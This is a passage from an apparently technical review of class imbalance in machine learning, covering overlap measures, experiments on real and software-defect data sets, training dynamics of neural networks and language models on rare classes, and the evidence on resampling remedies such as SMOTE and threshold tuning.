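| Class ratio | N1 as share of links | N1 as share of examples | Minority examples nearest to a majority example |
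|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4:1 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 9:1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 99:1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

No classifier could do better than guessing in any row. Yet at 99:1 both forms of N1 suggest that the classes barely overlap, because nearly every link joins two majority examples. The third measure suggests that overlap increases as the classes become more imbalanced.

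Resampling can distort N1 further. At 9:1, a completely mixed data set of 1,000 examples has about 180 links between the classes. Copying minority examples until each class has 900 doesn't change that number, because every copy links to its original at distance zero. N1 as a share of links then falls from 0.18 to 0.10, whereas it would be 0.50 if each class had 900 distinct examples.

### Changing the class frequencies in real data

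Weiss and Provost varied the class frequencies within each of their 26 real data sets. This kept the features, labels and class overlap the same, so they did not need to measure overlap. They set aside a quarter of each data set for testing, with the natural class frequencies. They drew training sets of a fixed size from the rest, with the minority class making up between 2% and 95% of each, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

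They also adjusted the trees' threshold to account for the altered class frequencies, a step Provost had criticised earlier researchers for omitting. For balanced training sets, this adjustment reduced the error rate by an average of 10.6% in relative terms.

Judged by error rate, a balanced training set was not among the best choices for any of the twelve most skewed data sets. On Connect-4, the error rate was 27.6% with balanced training data and 7.7% with a 2% minority. Low error rates can be misleading, however. On Abalone, training with a 2% minority gave the lowest error rate, 9.0%, but always predicting the majority class would give 8.7%. On Optdigits, though, raising the minority from its natural 9.9% to 40% cut the error rate from 4.7% to 2.8%, so a shortage of minority examples lowered the trees' overall accuracy there.

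AUC shows more clearly how well a classifier has learned. A balanced training set was among the best choices for 19 of the 26 data sets. The natural class distribution was not among the best choices for 12 data sets, and in 11 of those the best training sets had a larger share of minority examples. On Letter-a, AUC rose from 0.77 with the natural 3.9% minority examples to 0.95 with 80%. The next table compares data sets with different amounts of training data.

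| Data set | Training examples | Minority examples at 2% | AUC at 2% | AUC at 10% | AUC at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 89,000 | 1,780 | 0.843 | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| Adult | 8,800 | 175 | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.851 |
| Blackjack | 4,000 | 80 | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.713 |
| Kr-vs-kp | 1,150 | 23 | 0.937 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Move | 1,130 | 23 | 0.574 | 0.632 | 0.735 |
| Yeast | 320 | 6 | 0.547 | 0.650 | 0.720 |

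Skew made almost no difference to the ranking on Phone, where even a 2% minority meant about 1,780 examples. It made the ranking worse on the smaller data sets, by an amount that also depended on the problem. Kr-vs-kp and Move had the same number of minority examples, but AUC fell by 0.06 on Kr-vs-kp, whose classes are easy to separate, and by 0.16 on Move, whose classes are not.

Because the training size is fixed, the table cannot separate the effect of the class ratio from that of the number of minority examples. A further experiment gives a hint, in which Weiss and Provost repeated the work on seven data sets with smaller training sets, down to 1/128 of the original size. For Adult, that is about 68 examples. Trees trained on 68 examples with 80% minority had a higher AUC than trees trained on twice as many with 40% minority. Both training sets contained about 55 minority examples, but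 the first had 14 majority examples and the second had 82, so the extra majority examples had made the ranking worse.

Neither the threshold nor absolute rarity can explain that result, so the class ratio itself did harm on these data. However, this is one comparison on one data set, with very little training data and one learning program. A likely cause is that, where the classes overlap, additional majority examples break up the minority leaves of an unpruned tree.

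According to Napierala and Stefanowski, Batista and colleagues compared seven learning methods on 20 real data sets in 2012 and found that, on average, the loss in AUC became significant when the minority class made up 10% of the data or less. Support vector machines lost less than the other methods, except when the imbalance was most extreme.

### A study of 374 software data sets

The largest attempt to compare the factors is a study of software defect prediction, where the classes are usually imbalanced. *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques* (2018) examined 101 public data sets. In 64% of these data sets, fewer than 30% of the modules were defective.

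For *When Data Quality Issues Collide*, published in December 2025, Dapaah and Grabowski collected 374 such data sets, each with at least 100 modules. They scored every data set for class imbalance, class overlap, irrelevant features, outlying feature values and attribute noise, meaning variation in the features that says nothing about the class. Wrong labels and small subconcepts were not among the factors. Their imbalance score for a class ratio of *r*:1 works out as

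(*r* − 1)² / (*r*² + 1),

which is 0 for balanced classes, 0.68 at 6:1 and 0.98 at 99:1. The middle half of the data sets had ratios between roughly 4:1 and 22:1.

They trained five learners on each data set with default settings and measured balanced accuracy on a single test split. For each learner they then fitted an explainable boosting machine, a model that predicts balanced accuracy by adding up a separate curve for each factor:

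balanced accuracy ≈ constant + *f*₁(imbalance) + *f*₂(overlap) + … + *f*₅(outliers).

The size of each curve's contributions gives that factor's share of the total influence.

| Learner | Mean balanced accuracy | Imbalance | Overlap | Irrelevant features | Attribute noise | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 24% | 34% | 27% | 9% | 6% |
| Random forest | 0.65 | 31% | 32% | 23% | 7% | 7% |
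| Naive Bayes | 0.63 | 15% | 15% | 12% | 46% | 12% |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 34% | 30% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Support vector machine | 0.53 | 21% | 27% | 22% | 22% | 8% |

Overlap had the largest influence on decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, while imbalance had the largest influence on the neural network. For random forests, overlap and imbalance had almost equal influence. The support vector machine results mean little because it barely did better than guessing, which Dapaah and Grabowski attribute partly to its default settings. They concluded that overlap was the most consistently harmful factor and that imbalance was itself a major cause of poor performance.

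Performance began to suffer at scores of 0.20 for overlap and 0.65 to 0.70 for imbalance (ratios of about 5.5:1 to 6.5:1). Dapaah and Grabowski call these scores "tipping points" and infer from them that overlap does harm earlier than imbalance.

The tipping points are probably a product of the method. A tipping point is where a curve crosses from positive to negative, and explainable boosting machines centre each curve so that its contributions average zero over the data sets. A steadily falling curve must therefore cross zero near the average data set. The average scores for overlap (0.21) and imbalance (0.68) were almost equal to their tipping points, as were those for irrelevant features (average 0.96, tipping point 0.94) and outliers (average 0.08, tipping point 0.07 to 0.08). A collection of less skewed data sets would probably have given a lower tipping point for imbalance.

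Dapaah and Grabowski themselves describe the decline as starting earlier. For trees, forests and the neural network, performance fell steadily once the imbalance score passed about 0.2, a ratio of 2:1. It fell more sharply beyond 0.7, but the score compresses every ratio above 6.5:1 into that last part of its scale.

The influence of imbalance is also hard to interpret, partly because imbalance shifts the decision threshold. In the example with two Gaussian classes at *d* = 2, this shift lowers the Bayes classifier's balanced accuracy from 0.84 at 1:1 to 0.76 at 6:1 and 0.64 at 22:1. Dapaah and Grabowski also did not include the number of defective modules as a factor. A data set of 100 modules with a ratio of 6:1 has only about 14 defective ones, so some of the apparent harm from imbalance may come from the small number of defective modules.

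The overlap score adds another bias. When N1 is the share of links, even completely mixed classes score below 0.20 at ratios above about 8:1. The overlap would then look modest beside the high imbalance, and the model would attribute to imbalance harm that the two cause together. The results therefore show that imbalance helps to predict failure after accounting for measured overlap, but not how much better the same learners would do if only the class ratio changed. Dapaah and Grabowski also caution that their model does not establish causes.

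An earlier study of software data, by Song and colleagues (2019), linked poor performance more directly to imbalance. According to Dapaah and Grabowski, Song's team tested seven classifiers and 17 methods for handling imbalance on 27 data sets. The team found that even moderate imbalance markedly degraded classifiers with default settings, and recommended special methods for data at least that imbalanced. In both studies, skewed software data were harder to learn from. But Dapaah and Grabowski cite the earlier study as an example of research on a single factor, where damage from overlap or a shortage of defective modules can be mistaken for the effect of imbalance. Of the 374 data sets, 368 had both imbalance and overlap to some degree.

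An experiment that changes imbalance and overlap separately within each data set would be more informative. Dapaah and colleagues published a plan for one in June 2026. They will use a neural network and expect to include 40 to 50 software data sets. They will vary the class ratio from 1:1 to 5:1, and increase overlap by moving examples near the boundary 80% of the way towards their nearest neighbour in the other class. They will use nine combinations of the two to test whether the effects interact. They will measure both factors again after every change, because changing one can shift the score for the other.

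The plan has two weaknesses. It balances the training sets by copying minority examples, which lowers N1 without making the classes easier to separate. Its highest ratio, 5:1, has an imbalance score of 0.62, and more than half of the 374 data sets were probably more skewed than that.

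## Does imbalance do harm of its own in training neural networks?

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights in many small steps, so it can fail on a rare class if it hasn't trained for long enough, even when the data contain all the information it needs. This is the best argument that imbalance does harm by itself, since it applies even when the classes don't overlap, every label is correct and the minority class has only one subconcept.

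### How the majority class dominates the gradient

Each training step calculates the gradient of the average loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. At a ratio of 99:1, the majority class supplies 99% of the terms in that average. In *An improved algorithm for neural network classification of imbalanced training sets*, Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues (1993) found that the majority class can dominate the gradient so much that the error on the minority class rises at first and then falls very slowly.

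The smallest possible network, a logistic regression with one input, shows how this happens. Suppose 99 working pumps all have a vibration reading of −0.5 and one faulty pump has a reading of +0.5. The network gives each pump the score *wx* + *b*, where *x* is the reading, *w* its weight and *b* the intercept. The loss for each pump is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to its correct class. Both *w* and *b* start at zero, and the step size is 1.

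In the first step, the faulty pump pushes the intercept up by 0.005 and the working pumps together push it down by 0.495. Both classes push *w* up, but only by 0.25 in total. The fall in the intercept outweighs the rise in *w*, so the predicted probability that the faulty pump is faulty drops from 50% to 41%.

| Step | Probability of "faulty", faulty pump | Probability of "faulty", working pumps | Boundary |
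|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 1 | 41% | 35% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 19% | 8% | 1.87 |
| 70 | 11% | 1.5% | 1.45 |
| 220 | 19% | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 560 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 2,700 | 91% | 0.1% | 0.25 |

The probability the network gives to the faulty pump being faulty keeps falling until about step 70. By then the network is nearly certain about the working pumps, so their gradient has shrunk enough for the faulty pump's gradient to matter. The network first classifies the faulty pump correctly at about step 560. With one pump of each kind, it would do so after a single step.

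However, the faulty pump has a higher predicted probability of a fault than the working pumps from the first step onwards, so AUC on these data is always 1. At step 70, any threshold between 1.5% and 11% would classify every pump correctly. The majority has slowed the learning of the intercept without harming the ranking. A larger network also has to learn which features to use, and the majority's dominance might then delay the ranking too.

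### Later theory of the same effect

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call the early loss of performance the "minority initial drop". They worked out when it occurs. Let *C* be the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of the minority's, and let α be the angle between the two gradients. For small steps, the minority's loss falls only if

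1 + *C* cos α > 0.

If the two classes' gradients point in similar directions, learning one class helps the other and the imbalance does no harm. If they conflict, cos α is negative and a large enough *C* makes the minority's loss rise. In the pump example, cos α is −0.6 and *C* starts at the imbalance ratio, so the minority's loss rises at first for any ratio above about 1.7:1.

Francazi and colleagues tested rescaling each class's gradient to the same length before adding the gradients together. On data with a ratio of 60:1, ordinary gradient descent cut minority recall to zero within the first epoch (one pass through the training data). After about 200 epochs, the network trained with rescaled gradients had already beaten the ordinary network's best result in 3,500 epochs. Both networks trained on the same examples, so a shortage of minority examples cannot explain the difference. But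 rescaling the gradients also gives the minority more weight in the loss, so a lower effective threshold for predicting the minority class may account for part of the gain.

Most networks train on small random batches, where rescaling doesn't work as well as it does on all the data at once. At 60:1, a batch of 64 holds about one minority example. Its gradient may point in a very different direction from the class average, and rescaling changes only the gradient's length. The initial drop disappeared when Francazi and colleagues oversampled the minority so that every batch held equal numbers from each class.

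They concluded that the cause is the difference between the two classes' gradients, not imbalance itself, because a class that is hard to learn can produce the same difference. Imbalance creates this difference at the start of training, so the difference is a mediator, like small disjuncts in Jo and Japkowicz's account.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) explains why the intercept moves first. It reports that networks begin by learning the best prediction that ignores the features, which is to give every example the class frequencies as its probabilities. With imbalanced classes and a threshold of 0.5, this prediction puts every example in the majority class. The paper derives an exact solution for how a simple linear network trains and finds this early bias towards the majority.

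### Does enough training remove the harm?

There is a strong theoretical reply to these results. When a straight boundary can separate the training classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss used above moves the boundary towards the one with the maximum margin as training continues indefinitely. This is the boundary with the greatest possible distance from the nearest training examples, with the intercept treated as one more weight. The result holds whatever positive weights the user gives the two classes, so neither the class ratio nor reweighting changes the final boundary unless it changes which examples lie nearest.

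On separable data, the effect of weighting an example eventually becomes negligible. An example's margin *m* is its score, counted as positive when the example is on the correct side of the boundary. When *m* is large, an example with weight *c* adds about *c*e^(−*m*) to the loss, which equals e^(−(*m* − ln *c*)). A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 99, or about 4.6. On separable data, larger network weights always lower the loss further, so the margins keep growing and this fixed difference becomes small relative to them.

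This takes a long time. In the pump example, the intercept settles near −2.3, half of ln 99, and the boundary lies at about 2.3/*w*. The maximum-margin boundary is at zero, but *w* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The boundary takes about 2,700 steps to get halfway there, from 0.5, where the faulty pump is, to 0.25. Getting to 0.05 takes about 200 billion steps, and in practice training stops long before that. Many programs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step and so stops them from growing without limit. The class ratio can therefore have a lasting effect on the boundary.

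Any boundary that lies between the classes classifies all the training examples correctly, but its position still matters for new examples. A boundary at 0.25 misclassifies a faulty pump with a reading of 0.2, which a boundary at zero would catch. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong showed that the maximum-margin boundary can also be a poor one when the data have many features and few minority examples.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, studied the delay in networks with curved boundaries, where the maximum-margin result for straight ones does not directly apply. Under their assumptions, each solution for the full data lies close to one that fits only the majority. Training can settle near this majority-only solution, where the gradients are tiny, and take a long time to leave. They tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on two-class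 image data in which about 3% of the images came from the minority class. They trained the network on the majority alone, then switched to the full data. The network needed another 469 epochs on average to settle at the full-data solution, although its weights changed by only 0.6%.

Standard training runs often last a few hundred epochs, so a delay of 469 epochs is long enough to matter. But the delay was measured by when the weights settled, and minority predictions may have become correct much earlier. Starting from a network that has not been trained on any minority examples is also a harder test than ordinary training. Bachoc and colleagues report that the dependence on training time persists with AdamW, a widely used rule for turning gradients into weight updates (an optimiser).

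### Old experiments with deeper networks

In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues repeated two classic experiments with networks of one to five hidden layers. One used Japkowicz's interval domains, in which the classes alternate along a line without overlapping, and the other used the five-feature Gaussian clusters of Prati, Batista and Monard. They trained each network for 300 epochs and, like Japkowicz, reported the best of four layer sizes on balanced test sets.

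Deeper networks did much better when the minority class had several subconcepts. In the largest interval domains, the five-layer network was almost perfect with one or two subconcepts per class at every ratio up to 16:1, and did moderately to very well with four, but it still failed with eight or sixteen. This fits the explanation that Japkowicz's networks were too small for the more complex domains.

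The result for the simplest domain, with one piece for each class, is more surprising. At a ratio of 16:1, the smallest training set has 156 majority and about 10 minority examples. The three-layer network's G-mean was 1 when the classes were balanced, but only about 0.7 to 0.8 at the two highest ratios. If the network classified every majority example correctly, it found only 49% to 64% of the minority at those ratios. A nearest-neighbour classifier would be expected to miss about 4% of the minority at 16:1, for a G-mean of 0.98.

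Ten examples are therefore enough to place this boundary fairly well, but the network did not learn it from them. It had enough capacity, since one hidden layer can represent a single cut. The five-layer network came close to a G-mean of 1 on the same data at every ratio. A plausible explanation is that the shallower networks had not finished training. A network's output depends on the product of weights in successive layers, so a deeper network can sometimes make its output steeper in fewer steps. The largest training set also gives about 16 times as many updates in 300 epochs, so better results there could reflect longer training as well as more examples.

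These results count against the claim that imbalance is harmless whenever the classes are separable. The claim holds for the Bayes classifier and for some learners with enough examples in every subconcept, but not for every network trained in an ordinary way. Ghosh and colleagues did not report AUC or train the shallow networks for longer, so the harm could lie in the threshold, as in the pump example, and might disappear with more training. With two subconcepts per class and the smallest training set, the three-layer network had a G-mean of zero at the two highest ratios, but it could still have ranked the examples well.

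### Why depth did not help with overlap

In the Gaussian experiment, overlap and skew together greatly reduced performance, and adding layers made almost no difference. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a limit on what depth can do, but the Bayes classifier's scores show that more layers could have improved little. At a ratio of 99:1, its G-mean is 0.42 when the class means are 1 apart on each feature, 0.94 at 2 apart and 0.998 at 3 apart. In the networks, too, the effect of skew became minimal at a distance of 3 and disappeared at 4.

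Depth did raise G-mean when the two clusters coincided exactly, so that the features carried no information. Ghosh and colleagues doubted that the deeper networks had learned anything meaningful there, and G-mean can rise without such learning. A classifier that labels a random 10% of examples as the minority has a G-mean of 0.3, while one that always predicts the majority has a G-mean of zero. A deep network that memorises chance patterns can therefore score higher than one that has correctly learned that the features are useless.

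When Ghosh and colleagues used data with two subconcepts per class and overlap, increasing the network from one layer to three helped, a fourth layer added little, and a fifth was harmful on balance.

### Images and text

Ghosh and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images, to distinguish pairs of classes. They randomly discarded images to reduce the minority class from 50% of the examples to 2.5%. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this made almost no difference for an easy pair, dresses and sneakers. For two hard pairs, shirts and coats, and pullovers and shirts, the G-mean of a network with one convolutional layer fell by about 70 percentage points. In CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, it fell by 12 points for frogs and ships and by about 30 for most of the harder pairs. Adding layers sometimes helped at first, but further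 layers often made performance worse, which they attribute to overfitting.

*The Class Imbalance Problem in Deep Learning* (Ghosh, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024) extended the work and reported the best depth for each data set. On the hardest clothing pairs, G-mean now fell only from about 0.9 to just below 0.8. Different training sets may explain part of the change, but the smaller drop suggests that much of the damage in 2021 depended on the network and its training rather than on the images.

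The 2024 study also included computer-drawn shapes with added noise. On the easiest shape task, telling stars from squares, G-mean fell as the class ratio rose to 16:1, from about 0.95 to below 0.8 with the large training set and from about 0.7 to 0.55 with the small one. Performance also fell with imbalance on the easiest text-classification task. Dropout, early stopping and lowering the learning rate when progress stalled rarely helped much.

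In the image experiments, as in many older ones, the minority class had fewer examples as its share fell. The earlier *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda and colleagues, 2017) gives some help in separating the effect of a smaller share from that of fewer examples. It found that imbalance harmed performance on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The study mainly measured performance by a multi-class version of AUC, so an unsuitable threshold is not the obvious explanation. Oversampling until the classes were equal in size worked best in almost all the tests.

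Because copies add no information, the performance that oversampling recovered cannot have been lost to a shortage of examples. Buda and colleagues also found that oversampling did not cause their networks to overfit, although it can with some older learning methods. Their results are among the best evidence that imbalance itself can impair a network's training on real data.

They do not show whether the majority's gradient was responsible. The study of software defects that Dapaah and colleagues announced in June 2026 may provide more evidence. They plan to vary imbalance and overlap, training a fixed network for 100 epochs without class weights or early stopping, and to record gradients, weights and errors after every epoch.

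### Rare tokens and the choice of optimiser

Imbalance is much greater in language models. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and each of the 100,000 or more tokens in a model's vocabulary is a class. Word frequencies in text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the *k*th most common word is proportional to 1/*k*. Rare tokens together therefore make up a large part of the data, so failing on them raises the average loss. In a two-class problem with a 99:1 ratio, by contrast, failing on the minority class affects only 1% of the examples.

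Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small version of the GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text with two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes each step in proportion to the gradient of a random batch. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency.

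A simplified calculation in the paper shows why. Suppose each class has its own weight to learn, and class *k* has frequency π*ₖ*. With step size *a*, the share of the initial error that remains after *t* steps of gradient descent is

(1 − *a*π*ₖ*)^*t*.

With a step size of 1, a class that makes up 10% of the data has almost no error left after 1,000 steps, while one that makes up 0.01% still has 90% of its error. A larger step size wouldn't solve this because it would make training unstable for the common classes. Kunstner and colleagues also proved how fast the loss on each class falls when the data are separable, all examples of a class are identical, and each class has its own feature. Under gradient descent in continuous time, the loss on class *k* falls like 1/(π*ₖt*), so a class 99 times rarer takes about 99 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, a simplified relative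 of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency.

Their image experiments test whether SGD falls behind Adam because of class imbalance or because of something peculiar to language. The two performed similarly on a subset of ImageNet with equal classes. On a subset of similar size, where the frequency of the *k*th most common class was proportional to 1/*k*, SGD fell behind Adam on the rare classes. In smaller experiments, the gap remained when they used all the data at every step, so it isn't caused by random batches often missing rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight improved SGD.

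This is strong evidence that imbalance can slow training by itself, because changing only the optimiser removed much of the harm. Most of the evidence concerns training loss, though Kunstner and colleagues saw a similar pattern on held-out text for GPT-2. They also found that when all examples are nearly at right angles to one another in feature space, the network learns each one independently, and gradient descent fits rare classes as fast as common ones. Imbalance therefore does not always slow training, even with gradient descent.

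The advantage of sign descent also depends on how skewed the data are. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. As the vocabulary grows, sign descent scales better than gradient descent if word frequencies follow Zipf's law, but worse if they fall off more steeply.

A newer optimiser, Muon, treats the weights in a layer as a matrix and makes the update equally large in every independent direction, so frequent patterns cannot dominate it. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps. Its loss on held-out text was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. In a separate task, where some facts appeared far more often than others, both optimisers did well on the common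 facts, but Muon did better on the rare ones. Small models trained on children's stories in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) learned both frequent and rare tokens faster with Muon than with Adam or SGD, so Muon's advantage is not confined to rare classes.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, showed that Adam and similar methods can settle on too low a probability for a rare token, even when learning is faster. When the token appears, its large gradient should raise its probability, but the gradient also enlarges the running average that divides the step. This average shrinks during the long gap before the next appearance, so the many small downward steps become relatively larger.

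For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derived the final probability as a share of the token's true frequency:

κ / [2(e^(κ/2) − 1)].

Here κ is the gap between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory, both counted in steps. The share is 77% at κ = 1 and 3% at κ = 10. It does not depend on the learning rate, so lowering the rate does not remove the bias, whereas SGD does not have this bias at any rate.

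Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data with known probabilities. With a memory of 20 steps, Adam typically gave rare tokens about 7% of the probability they should have had. With a memory of 1,000 steps, it gave them about 94%. SGD gave them about 80%, a shortfall Kar attributes to unfinished training, but came closest overall to the true distribution. The bias may matter little in large models, which are trained with very large batches. With 4 million tokens per batch and a memory of 20 steps, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. Kar expects the bias to affect more of the vocabulary in fine-tuning, where batches are often small, but has not tested this in a large model.

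## Do remedies aimed at overlap, noise and small subgroups work better than rebalancing?

If class overlap or wrong labels cause a classifier's failures, treating them should help more than equalising the class counts. An engineer could test this on the pump records by training two classifiers, one after duplicating the records of faulty pumps until the classes are equal, and the other after removing doubtful records without rebalancing. If the second classifier did better on new pumps, overlap or noise would look like the cause.

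That inference is weak because, when overlap and imbalance do harm only in combination, removing either one removes the harm. The success of a remedy for one is therefore little evidence about the role of the other. Batista, Prati and Monard (2005), in *Balancing Strategies and Class Overlapping*, found that rebalancing usually helped on data that were both highly imbalanced and highly overlapped, which is consistent with either imbalance or overlap being the cause.

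Remedies also change things they don't target. Cluster-based oversampling, for example, alters the class ratio and the effective threshold. Many methods for cleaning overlap remove only majority examples. One such rule removes those with at least two minority examples among their three nearest neighbours. In an area where the classes are thoroughly mixed and the minority's share is η, this rule removes a fraction 3η² − 2η³ of the majority examples. At η = 0.4 it removes 35% of them, which raises the minority's share to 51%. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 then assigns the area to the minority, but lowering the threshold to 0.4 on the original data would have had the same effect.

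Cleaning also cannot remove the overlap, because new pumps in the strip will still be ambiguous. At best, cleaning helps a learner draw a better boundary there.

### SMOTE followed by cleaning

In their 2004 study, Batista and colleagues combined rebalancing with cleaning. Applied to the pump data, their methods would work like this:

1. SMOTE adds 1,920 synthetic faulty pumps, about 48 for each real one.
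2. A cleaning rule removes examples of both classes. One version removes every Tomek link (two mutual nearest neighbours from opposite classes). The other uses the edited nearest neighbour rule (ENN), which here removes any example whose label differs from those of at least two of its three nearest neighbours.

Cleaning is useful here because SMOTE also generates synthetic examples from mislabelled ones. The two mislabelled pumps would produce about 96 synthetic ones, many of them among the working pumps.

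The order of SMOTE and ENN matters too. In an area where the classes are thoroughly mixed at a ratio of 9:1, ENN alone would remove 97% of the minority examples and 3% of the majority, even if every label were correct. After SMOTE balances the area, ENN removes half of each. Where SMOTE gives the minority a 70% share, ENN raises it to 89%. ENN therefore leaves the boundary roughly where SMOTE put it but makes each side purer. This may keep a tree from fitting chance patterns.

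Batista and colleagues compared ten treatments on the fifteen problems described earlier, which came from thirteen data sets, two of them used twice. They cited the untreated results as evidence that imbalance does not systematically hinder learning. Across the problems, the AUC of pruned C4.5 trees has a rank correlation of 0.43 with the imbalance ratio, so the more skewed problems were, if anything, easier. AUC correlates more strongly, at 0.69, with the number of minority examples. It was 0.58 on Haberman, which has 81 minority examples and a ratio below 3:1, and 0.94 on Satimage, which has 626 and a ratio of 9:1.

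The next table averages their results over the fifteen problems.

| Treatment | Target | Mean AUC, pruned | Mean AUC, unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.847 | 0.905 |
| Tomek links, majority examples only | overlap and noise | 0.852 | 0.900 |
| Neighbourhood cleaning, majority examples only | overlap and noise | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Random undersampling | class counts | 0.862 | 0.878 |
| Random oversampling | class counts | 0.910 | 0.915 |
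| SMOTE | class counts | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| SMOTE with Tomek links | both | 0.893 | 0.904 |
| SMOTE with ENN | both | 0.903 | 0.908 |

Cleaning without rebalancing barely helped on average, and random oversampling, which copies minority examples, did best. It was never significantly worse than the best method when the trees were pruned, and only once when they were unpruned. This fits poorly with the view that overlap is the main problem.

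The results vary by data set. On Post-operative, a set of 90 patients, unpruned trees had an AUC of 0.48 with SMOTE and Tomek links, against 0.78 with no treatment, which lowers the method's average. Without that set, SMOTE with Tomek links has a higher average than random oversampling, 0.934 to 0.930. Batista and colleagues recommend their combined methods for data with few minority examples, and on Haberman the Tomek version raised the AUC of unpruned trees from 0.68 to 0.78. But on five of the fifteen problems, adding the Tomek step to SMOTE changed neither the AUC nor the number of leaves, so it probably removed no examples.

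Much of the benefit of copying minority examples seems to come from protecting minority leaves against C4.5's pruning. In the table, turning off pruning raised the mean AUC by 0.058 with no change to the data, nearly as much as the 0.063 that random oversampling added to pruned trees. Two very small sets, Flag and Post-operative, supply more than half of both gains. Leaving the data unchanged was significantly worse than the best treatment on five problems with pruned trees, but on only one with unpruned trees. Batista and colleagues suggest that oversampling works because it directly addresses the lack of minority examples, but copies contain no new information.

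### Filtering out wrong labels

Noise filtering is harder when one class is rare, because most of the mislabeled examples near the boundary are labeled as minority. Szeghalmy and Fazekas generated 810 artificial data sets with 60 to 140 minority examples and imbalance ratios from about 3:1 to 19:1, then swapped randomly chosen labels. When the number of wrong labels was 32% of the size of the minority class, on average half of the minority labels and 4% of the majority labels at the boundary were wrong.

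One study trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on data cleaned by noise filters and concluded that cleaning the minority class is important, although most undersampling methods clean only the majority. Versions of edited nearest neighbours (ENN) worked well at moderate noise levels. At high levels, filters that model each class as a mixture of Gaussian clusters did well. But a filter can also delete correct minority examples, as one of the study's illustrations shows.

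Szeghalmy and Fazekas knew which labels were wrong, so their study is good evidence that filtering can treat real noise. But they judged the filters by how well classifiers trained on balanced data performed, so the study doesn't compare filtering with rebalancing.

### Rebalancing with stronger learners

In *SMOTE*, the paper that introduced the method, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) compared it with moving the decision threshold. They tried 17 thresholds, from 0.5 down to 0, at the leaves of C4.5 trees. SMOTE combined with undersampling gave a better trade-off between recall and false alarms over the whole range. Resampling must have improved how those trees ranked cases, since moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

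Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, asked whether this still holds for modern learners. They started with 128 imbalanced data sets and dropped seven because of technical problems and 48 because CatBoost, a program that builds many small trees in sequence, had an AUC above 0.99 without any treatment. CatBoost therefore separated the classes almost perfectly in more than a third of the original data sets, despite the imbalance.

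On the remaining 73 datasets, they tested seven learners, including LightGBM and XGBoost, which resemble CatBoost, and the older AdaBoost. They chose settings and thresholds on a validation set and repeated each experiment seven times.

| Learner | F1, untreated, threshold 0.5 | F1, tuned threshold | F1, SMOTE, threshold 0.5 | AUC, untreated | AUC, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.411 | 0.673 | 0.804 |
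| Support vector machine | 0.366 | – | 0.483 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.462 | 0.790 | 0.808 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.487 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.513 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.889 | 0.887 |

Tuning the decision threshold improved CatBoost's F1-score about as much as SMOTE did. Tuning raised the score by 0.088, while SMOTE raised it by 0.085 with the threshold fixed at 0.5 and left AUC practically unchanged. For CatBoost, the treatable harm from imbalance was therefore in the threshold rather than in what the model had learned.

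The neural network is the clear exception. Its AUC rose by 0.13 with SMOTE and by 0.12 with plain copies. As in the image experiments by Buda and colleagues, the gain from copies suggests that imbalance hampered the network's training.

The way researchers choose settings explains some of the disagreement with earlier studies. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor chose the oversampling settings that scored best on the test data, SMOTE and its variants appeared to improve every learner. They say this practice was common in earlier work. It favours oversampling, which adds settings to choose from and so gives more chances of scoring well by luck.

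Their experiment provides little evidence about why the data were difficult. They note that their collection probably contains many of the other difficulty factors, and that their advice holds whichever factor is responsible. They also didn't test any method aimed only at overlap or noise.

The average results in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) seem to conflict with them, but most of the conflict disappears when the results are separated by learner. Over 45 tasks, SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.076 on average, while a tuned threshold alone raised it by 0.059.

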